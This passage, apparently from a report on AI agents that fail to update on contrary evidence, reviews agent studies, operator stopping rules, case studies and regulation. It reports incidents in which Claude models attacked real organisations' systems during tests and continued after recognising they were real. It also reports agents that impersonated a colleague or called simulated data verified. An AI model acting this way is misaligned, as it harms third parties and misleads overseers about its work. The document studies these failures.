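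Pakhomov and colleagues created these database conflicts themselves, but similar ones also arose naturally. In the runs that supplied the grid experiment, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases (37%), the grid contained a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as entered.

### Belief inertia

An agent may also fail to use a true observation it has just received. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulation that describes rooms and objects in words. One agent read that a knife was on the countertop, wrote that it still needed to find a knife, and searched elsewhere. They report that this kind of neglect was the main type of failure in unsuccessful runs.

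To find out when the mistake arose, they measured the agent's beliefs, meaning what its answers implied about the situation. They added a yes-or-no question to the agent's text, such as whether the key was in the box, and compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the situation, so they subtracted the gap that the same question produced without the history:

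belief = (score of "yes" − score of "no", with the history) − (the same gap without the history)

If the gap is 2 with the history and 3 without it, the result is −1, which means the history has moved the model towards "no". The sign was reversed where "no" is the true answer, so that a positive value always means a correct belief.

Wang and colleagues took 100 cases in which an agent had neglected an observation and measured the agent's belief at three points. The value was close to zero before the agent acted, strongly negative after it acted but before it saw the result, and slightly higher but still negative once the result arrived. The agents had formed a wrong expectation from their own action and largely kept it, which the researchers call belief inertia. A Kalman filter behaves much the same way when its gain is close to zero.

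Adding a correct description of the situation to the end of the text made the measured beliefs correct and helped the agents complete more of their tasks. The agents could therefore use the information. This doesn't show that their earlier expectation had kept them from using it before, because repeating a fact at the end of the text might also help a model that had overlooked it.

The choice of cases also limits the result. Wang and colleagues selected the 100 cases because the agent had neglected the observation, so a wrong belief afterwards is almost to be expected. The cases do show that the strong wrong belief appeared between the action and its result, but they can't show how often agents fail to update.

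#### Predict, verify and update

As a remedy, they have the agent write, before each action, what it expected to observe, whether the observation agrees, and a revised description of the situation. This description replaces the long history in the model's input.

The routine raised the success rate of DeepSeek V3.2, a large model used with prompting alone, by an average of 3.3 percentage points across three household and science simulations. It raised the success rates of two small models trained to use it by an average of 10.4 points. Individual results varied widely. A standard prompted agent improved from 55.7% to 56.4% on familiar ALFWorld tasks, while one of the small models improved from 13.7% to 45.3% on unfamiliar science tasks.

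The gain probably didn't come just from writing more, because a version that asked DeepSeek to reflect several times used more text than the routine but succeeded in fewer tasks (46.3%, compared with 49.8%).

The "prediction" may not be a real one, however, because in Wang and colleagues' equations the model already has the new observation when it writes down what it expected. It could therefore hide a mismatch by adjusting the expectation to fit the observation. A stricter version would record the prediction before the program returned the observation. Their measurements suggest that the final step, in which the agent rewrote its description, mattered most, since the belief value rose most there.

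### Evidence in 95 failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for agents ignoring evidence in longer tasks. In their first example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

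The main study covers 95 failed runs from two public collections. In most of them, teams of agents were answering questions or writing programs. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each run in full and recorded where the first serious error arose, whether anything before the failure contradicted it, and how the agents responded. Claude found contrary evidence in 68 runs (72%).

| What happened to the contrary evidence | Runs |
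|---|---|
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| An agent mentioned it but did not act on it | 19 |
| An agent received it, but none mentioned it | 41 |
| No agent received it | 1 |

In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), an agent had received the evidence, but no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to check the others' work noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

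An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and in 34 runs the agents responded, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses removed the error completely, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. Going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and the agents would have repeated it.

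Because the study left out successful runs, the 88% shows that contrary evidence was available in most of these failures, but not how often agents ignore such evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that agents receive contrary evidence in 1,000 runs. They act on it in 900, of which 10 fail, and ignore it in 100, of which 75 fail. The evidence went unused in 75 of the 85 failures, or 88%, although agents ignored it in only 10% of all runs.

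The use of Claude as the annotator is another weakness. No person checked a sample of its records, and it knew that every run had failed, which makes contradictions easier to find than they would have been during the run. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that mistake in 59% of them. This gives some indirect support for Claude's judgement of where the error began, but it doesn't test whether the agents had evidence against the error.

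### Solutions that agents found and did not use

For *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in which they placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. They measured how often the agents used the solutions, whether or not the task succeeded. In two sets of tasks, Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), the solution was a file in the agent's folder. In the third, AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps), it was a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted a solution as used if the agent ran any command that referred to it.

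| Tasks | gpt-oss-120b: found | gpt-oss-120b: used | GLM-4.7: found | GLM-4.7: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81% | 37% | 79% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98% | 17% | 53% | 6% |
| AppWorld | 98% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.3% |

Engländer and colleagues looked for signs that the agents had ignored the solutions because they suspected a trap. For the runs in which an agent didn't use the solution, they had a language model read what the agent wrote in the three turns after discovering it. The model found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as suspicious. On the software repairs, at least 96% of these runs contained no mention of the solution. The researchers checked 50 of the model's judgements by hand and agreed with the evidence it cited. However, written reasoning may leave out what influenced an agent, and one trained not to cheat on tests could pass over an obvious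 answer without comment.

The agents could use the solutions. When instructed to run the solution file on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of runs and completed 82% of the tasks. Sending it a message to reflect when it first came across the file, without pointing to the file, raised use from 37% to 53%. This suggests that agents lack a prompt to stop and think more than they lack the ability to understand what they find. However, the researchers knew exactly when to send the message, and an operator normally wouldn't.

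On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b also used the solutions it found more often when it reasoned more, 46% of the time with a lot of reasoning and 18% with little. By contrast, giving agents a special tool for editing files made them better at the software repairs but less likely to use the solutions they found. Renaming the file made little difference, even when the new name included an instruction to read it first.

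An agent can ignore an unexpected solution without being wrong about anything, which makes it different from evidence against a belief. But responding to either requires the agent to change its plan because of an observation, and improvements in one may carry over to the other. The instruction that most increased the use of planted solutions also raised success on the original Terminal-Bench, which had none, from 40.0% to 44.5%.

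Engländer and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. Agents often learn from examples of experts whose commands return the expected results, so they get little practice in changing their plans. If so, a surprising observation is a form of distribution shift. The researchers tried three changes to the training examples, and none made agents use solutions more often. One selected examples in which the agent began with curiosity, and the other two added surprises, such as files that disappeared and came back partway through a task. They tested only a few models, none among the strongest available in late 2026, so the figures may not apply to newer agents.

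### Three models with a false instruction

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes a case in which the false belief came from the instructions. In the tests, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into simulated computers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real organisations' systems. These runs involved three models, which responded differently to the evidence against what they had been told.

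Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7. In all four, the model eventually wrote that the system it had reached was real, but it didn't stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 suspected early on that the internet it was using was real. It wrote that if so, its planned next step would be a real attack, and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates for its connections and because the computers showed a date in 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. Mythos 5 never reconsidered, and when outside computers later reacted to what it had done, it took them for scripted parts of the test.

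The third, an internal research model, also treated real systems as part of the exercise for most of its run. It then found that one of them belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the task, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

#### How the evidence should have counted

The date was very weak evidence for a simulation, because a real computer in 2026 would show 2026 and a simulated one probably would too. It would look like proof of staging only to a model that expected an earlier year, perhaps because its training data ended before 2026. The certificates were also weak evidence, because an unfamiliar name may be missing from the model's training data. In both cases, Mythos 5 seems to have checked its situation against training data that was out of date. A wrong assumption made good evidence look false, as it did for the satellites and landers that discarded true readings.

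Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and carried on. Belief inertia doesn't explain this, because the model's stated belief did change. Its behaviour is closer to the 19 failed runs in which an agent mentioned the contrary evidence and did nothing about it. A method that only corrects beliefs might not have stopped it.

Mythos 5 was too sure that it was in a simulation, and it also required too little certainty before going ahead, so a better estimate alone might not have been enough. Even if it had put the chance of a simulation at 95%, a 5% chance of attacking a real organisation would still have been a good reason to stop and ask, since stopping would only have meant losing a test result.

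#### Anthropic's reading and others

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It found no sign that any model was pursuing its own goal, and it calls the models' false belief arguably reasonable, since realistic details are common in such tests. It also thinks Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever it believed. The model that stopped was the newest of the three, which fits the idea that more advanced models respond better. But Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison and says it would need more tests to be confident. The models also had different tasks, and an unrelated cloud account may have been a clearer sign than anything the other two saw.

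Anthropic says that when the model continued after recognising a real system, it did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But the company describes that reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs and gives no separate reason for the other two.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and which Anthropic's first search had missed. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model considered in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning that its target might belong to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned the model after the run, it answered 79% of the time that the target had been built for the exercise, and 21% of the time that the target was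 real but still part of the exercise. Because the model gave these answers afterwards, they are indirect evidence of what guided it during the run. SC Media also reports that Anthropic blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in the models, a harsher judgement than in July.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead describes the problem as a single fault in how AI companies obtain their tests, because the same outside company built all four tests. These readings are compatible. The faulty set-up explains why every model started with a false belief, but not why only one of the three models in the July report stopped when the evidence changed.

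Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models and has an interest in how people judge them. In July it promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run within a week. It has also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to employees as well as transcripts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they based a separate METR review, published in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August.

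### Explicit records of belief

If an agent's beliefs are scattered through its parameters and text, one remedy is to write them down in one place and update them by a fixed procedure. The predict, verify and update routine does this in ordinary language, while other designs impose stricter rules.

Chattopadhayay and Halder use a separate program, instead of the language model, to hold a probability for each possible state of the world and revise these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every observation. The program first adjusts them for how the last action may have changed the world, then for how well each state predicts the observation. The language model sees only the resulting probabilities and chooses an action. In the tiger example, it would receive "left 85%, right 15%" whatever the order of the sounds. Chattopadhayay and Halder report better results on the tiger problem and on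 a simulated network attack.

This ensures that observations affect the agent's probabilities, but someone has to supply the list of states and their probabilities in advance, which is possible for two doors but much harder for an office or the internet. The program can also contain errors. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that an earlier version of their algorithm mistakenly left out the first step, which gave wrong probabilities whenever the world could change. Because the language model no longer receives the original observations, it can't detect an observation that none of the listed states explains.

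*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent build its own list of rules. Each rule gives the result of an action under a certain condition, for example that heating a compound to 100°C breaks it down. The agent predicts the result of each action before taking it. If the prediction fails, the agent proposes one or more new rules to explain why, but it can't rely on a rule until later, independent observations have confirmed it. Counterexamples narrow or remove a rule.

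On ALFWorld, letting EvoBelief use learned rules raised its success rate from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4. Its advantage over another system that also learns from failed predictions varied widely. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no memory of past actions, EvoBelief succeeded in 66% of tasks and the other system in 35%. With GPT-5.4 and a memory of past actions, the figures were 77% and 72%.

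EvoBelief requires an agent to write down, before it runs a test, which result would support a hypothesis and which would count against it. This rule would have helped Mythos 5, because first asking what date a real computer would show would have made it harder to treat 2026 as proof of a simulation. But EvoBelief learns by trying things out, and an agent that is unsure whether its target is real can't safely find out by attacking it.

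A written record can also cause false beliefs. Pakhomov and colleagues' agents did worse when given a record that showed an error as already corrected, so a record should keep past mistakes visible and link each entry to the observations behind it. A short summary that replaces the history may leave out the only entry that would later have revealed a mistake.

The record must also allow for the instructions being wrong. Suppose an agent is told it has no internet access. If the designer leaves out the possibility that it does, that possibility keeps a probability of zero whatever the agent observes, as the map error did in the lander example.

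## How operators find and resolve a conflict between model and observation

When a model and an observation disagree, the operator has to find out which is wrong and decide what the system may do in the meantime. Suppose software controls the gates of a small dam. It forecasts the water level from the metered flow in and out, and a pressure gauge measures the actual level. The gauge reads 2 centimetres below the midnight forecast at one o'clock, 4 at two and 12 at six. The gauge may be drifting, or water may be leaking out by a route the model omits. If the operator wrongly blames the gauge, the leak grows, but trusting a faulty gauge may keep the gates shut until water runs over the top of the dam.

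A careful operator can go through seven steps:

1. Record each prediction, with its stated uncertainty, before the outcome arrives.
2. Treat a disagreement that lasts differently from a single outlier.
3. Look for evidence that shares no assumptions with the model or the sensor.
4. Run a cheap test on which the possible explanations predict different results.
5. Limit what the system may do until the answer is clear.
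6. Correct whichever was wrong, the model or the sensor.
7. Let the system resume only on evidence chosen in advance.

### The reason for each step

Someone who writes down a prediction after seeing the outcome can adjust it to fit. Old forecasts also reveal slow errors that are hard to see in new ones. If the dam's software restarts its forecast from the latest gauge reading every hour, each residual is only 2 centimetres and looks like noise, but the forecast made at midnight is off by the full 12 centimetres.

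Chance produces single outliers much more often than runs of them. If 1 reading in 100 falls outside its limits by chance, an operator who takes hourly readings will see an outlier about every four days. Three in a row would occur about once in a million hours, or roughly once a century, if the errors are independent. They may not be, since a steady wind can push water towards one end of a reservoir all night, but a lasting disagreement still justifies an investigation.

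The operator could check the gauge against a painted scale on the dam wall, which a person can read with a torch and which depends on neither the gauge nor the flow meters. A second gauge of the same make on the same bracket could share the first one's fault. If nobody can read the scale, the operator could lift the gauge out of the water, where it would read zero if it were sound and about −12 centimetres if it had drifted. More readings from the submerged gauge would not help, because they would be expected to keep falling under either explanation.

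Correcting the wrong part can hide the fault. If a leak caused the disagreement, recalibrating the gauge to match the forecast would remove the disagreement without fixing the leak. Retraining the model on readings from a drifting gauge would build the gauge's error into the model.

The operator should decide in advance what evidence would justify resuming use of the system, because people who want it back may accept weak evidence that it works. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) suggests that hospitals first run a model silently in a new setting, without showing its output to clinicians. Operators can test a corrected model the same way. To show with 95% confidence that the model fails in fewer than 1% of cases, they need about 300 consecutive cases without a failure, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have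 only about a 5% chance of such a run.

### When to stop the system

Let p be the probability that the model is wrong, L the loss if the system carries on with a wrong model, and C the cost of stopping. Carrying on costs p × L on average, and stopping costs C, so the operator should stop when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If carrying on with a wrong model would lose 1,000 and stopping costs 10, an operator should stop when the chance that the model is wrong is above 1%. (The figures for losses and costs here are illustrative.) An operator who is 98% sure that the model is right should therefore still stop, because carrying on would lose 20 on average, which is more than the cost of stopping.

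The threshold can also set the alarm level of a betting monitor. If the model initially had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a stake that has grown to about 10 raises that chance to 1%. Waiting for the stake to reach 100 would mean stopping at about 9%, which is too late for these costs. This assumes that the monitor's bet describes the fault reasonably well.

A test is worth running only if one of its results would change the decision. Suppose the probability p that the model is wrong is 5%, and without a test the operator would stop the system at a cost of 10. A test costs 1, detects 90% of wrong models and never rejects a correct one. If the model passes, p falls to 0.5% and the operator can keep the system running. The average total cost with the test is about 6.5, compared with 10 for stopping immediately. If the test detected only 80% of wrong models, p after a pass would be 1.04%,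 still above the threshold for stopping, so the operator would stop whatever the result and gain nothing from the test.

A third choice is to limit how far the software may move the gates. Suppose this limit causes a loss of 2 and reduces the loss from a wrong model to 100.

| Action | Cost if the model is right | Cost if the model is wrong | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 | below 0.2% |
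| Limit the system | 2 | 102 | 0.2% to 8% |
| Stop | 10 | 10 | above 8% |

When the operator can also limit the system, they should act earlier but shut it down later. At the original threshold of 1%, limiting the system gives an average loss of 3, compared with 10 for either of the other choices.

#### Abstaining on single cases

C. K. Chow's rule of 1970 makes the same comparison for each case that a classifier handles. If the most probable label has probability m, the classifier is wrong with probability 1 − m. When an error costs L and passing the case to a person costs C, the classifier should abstain if

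(1 − m) × L > C, or m < 1 − C/L

With the same costs, it should abstain whenever its confidence is below 99%. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule produces fewer errors at any given abstention rate.

That condition fails when the model is overconfident. A classifier that reports 99.5% confidence but is right only 90% of the time would never abstain under this rule. Each answer would cost 100 on average, while abstaining would cost 10. Chow's rule therefore handles difficult cases under a sound model, but an operator who doubts the model itself needs to get p from another source, such as a monitor or a check of past errors.

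### Where the procedure fails

When no independent source exists, the operator can look for an action that is acceptable under every explanation. At the dam, opening the gates slightly prevents an overflow if the gauge is wrong and wastes only a little water if it is right. If no such action exists, the operator has to compare the average loss from each action, using probabilities that are partly guesses.

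Two sources can also be only partly independent. If the dam wall is sinking, the painted scale and the gauge sink with it and show the same wrong level. Operators should therefore ask which single fault could make both sources wrong before they treat agreement as strong evidence.

Lack of time is the other main obstacle. Schiaparelli's software had only seconds to respond, as did the 737 MAX crews between false commands. Nobody can look for independent evidence and design a test in that time, so the designers have to work through these steps and program the response before the system goes into use. More time helps only if someone is monitoring the data, and nobody at JAXA was monitoring Hitomi's during its three ground contacts.

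### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance is a way to program the response. A complex controller, which its designers can't fully verify, runs the system under a monitor. If the system nears a state from which a simpler, verified controller could no longer keep it safe, the monitor switches to that controller. The monitor only has to check whether the simpler controller could still take over safely, not whether the complex one is wrong. Lui Sha described an early version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001.

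For example, a driverless car travelling at 20 metres per second, with a simple controller that can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, the car covers 10 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to hand over to the simple controller as soon as an obstacle is less than 50 metres ahead, even if the complex controller was about to steer around it.

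The guarantee also depends on a model. On an icy road where the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 100 metres and the handover comes far too late. It also comes too late if the monitor relies on the same faulty distance estimate as the complex controller. Designers can allow for both problems by assuming weaker braking and adding a separate sensor, but the simple controller will then take over more often when nothing is wrong.

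Braking is safe only where a stationary car is safe, which may not be true in the fast lane of a motorway. This danger raises C, the harm expected from stopping, in the stopping rule. If C is 500 and the loss is 1,000, the operator should carry on until p reaches 50%. If C is more than 1,000, the operator should never stop, whatever the value of p. If pulling over to the hard shoulder lowers C to 20, the threshold falls to 2%. But if pulling over also has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, C is 70 and the threshold is 7%. Testing the fallback is therefore useful, because a reliable one lets the operator act on weaker evidence.

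### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely sold program that warns staff when a patient's records suggest sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital did this three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, prompted by nurses' complaints about too many alerts.

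They then counted the alerts that the model generated at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's.

| Weeks after the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

In the first week, the number of alerts fell slightly because there were fewer patients, but the share of patients with an alert was already rising. An automatic check on that share might have detected the change before the nurses' complaints led to the pause. These figures combine data from multiple hospitals, and the pattern at a single hospital would have been less clear.

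The rise in alerts doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues, who include the head of Michigan's AI committee, call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. But hospitals had also cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and even an accurate model would have flagged a larger share of them. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy and do not say which explanation is right. Reviewing the records of a few dozen flagged patients could have helped to distinguish between them.

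The committee had a good reason to stop the alerts without knowing whether they were correct. Wong and colleagues point out that even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are overstretched. They add that hospitals had designed their responses to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, and these responses may not suit patients with COVID-19.

Switching off the alerts probably did little harm, because the model had performed poorly even before the pandemic. NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute, summarises a check of 38,455 Michigan hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic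 had reported 0.76 to 0.83 using a different definition of sepsis. These results appeared in 2021, a year after the hospital switched off the alerts.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, bought, renovated and resold homes through a business called Zillow Offers. Its profit depended on forecasting each home's sale price months ahead. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that in October 2021 the company stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations and limited capacity. About two weeks later, on 2 November, it announced it would close the business.

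Zillow Group (2021) gave a different reason for the closure. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, described overconfidence when he said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) treats the earlier explanation as a cover for overpaying in the pandemic's housing market. Both problems may have been real, because in its results the company also attributed lower revenue to limited renovation and resale capacity.

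The most direct signal, the gap between forecast and sale price, arrived late. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the company bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. It was therefore buying homes about three times as fast as it was learning their sale prices. A business like this also tends to buy the homes it overvalues, since owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Forecasts that are right on average across all homes can still be too high for the ones it buys.

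The company wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy, and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Fortune (2021) reports that the company held 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy another 8,200.

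These figures suggest that the company lost roughly $30,000 per home, both on homes it held and on those under contract. It had been buying about 745 homes a week, so each extra week of purchases may have cost about $22 million. Though rough, this estimate shows why it was worth pausing before anyone had settled the cause. The pause had limits, since the company still had to deal with the contracts it had already signed.

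Zillow could not reverse its purchases by switching off a system, as the hospital could reverse its decisions. An operator in that position needs to act on earlier, weaker signals, such as a fall in the model's updated forecasts for homes the operator has just bought. It could also limit purchases until there have been enough sales to test the forecasts. Zillow closed its home-buying business because it judged that expanding it would make the company's earnings too volatile.

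### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires designers to make human oversight possible. In the 2024 wording published by activeMind.legal, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system, and stop it "in a safe state". The last requirement is hard to meet when no safe state exists, as with a lander during its descent.

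*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists accuracy, robustness and record keeping alongside human oversight as requirements of the EU AI Act. Article 15 of the 2024 text requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifetime and includes backup plans as one way to make them robust. Article 26 requires operators to monitor a system in use, and to suspend it and inform its provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The article sets no numerical threshold, so operators still have to weigh the probability of harm against the consequences of stopping.

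These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start from 2 August 2026. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products covered by EU safety law.

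In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and to consider adjusting or rebuilding it if errors persist beyond set limits. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests that the bank consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. These recommendations resemble several of the seven steps.

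The new guidance is weaker in some respects. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the guidance drops early-warning metrics and the analysis of cases where staff overrode a model. Early warnings matter most when outcomes take months to arrive, as they did at Zillow. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that banks will face no criticism merely for not following the guidance, though the Federal Reserve's text adds that regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the regulators were still planning in July to ask for public comments on these.

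The US Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance in December 2024 on predetermined change control plans for medical devices. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes how it may modify an AI model and which tests the new version must pass. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency's draft guidance from January 2025 also recommends plans for monitoring a model's performance after release. A change control plan lets the manufacturer correct a model faster after a shift, but only for the kinds of change it foresaw.
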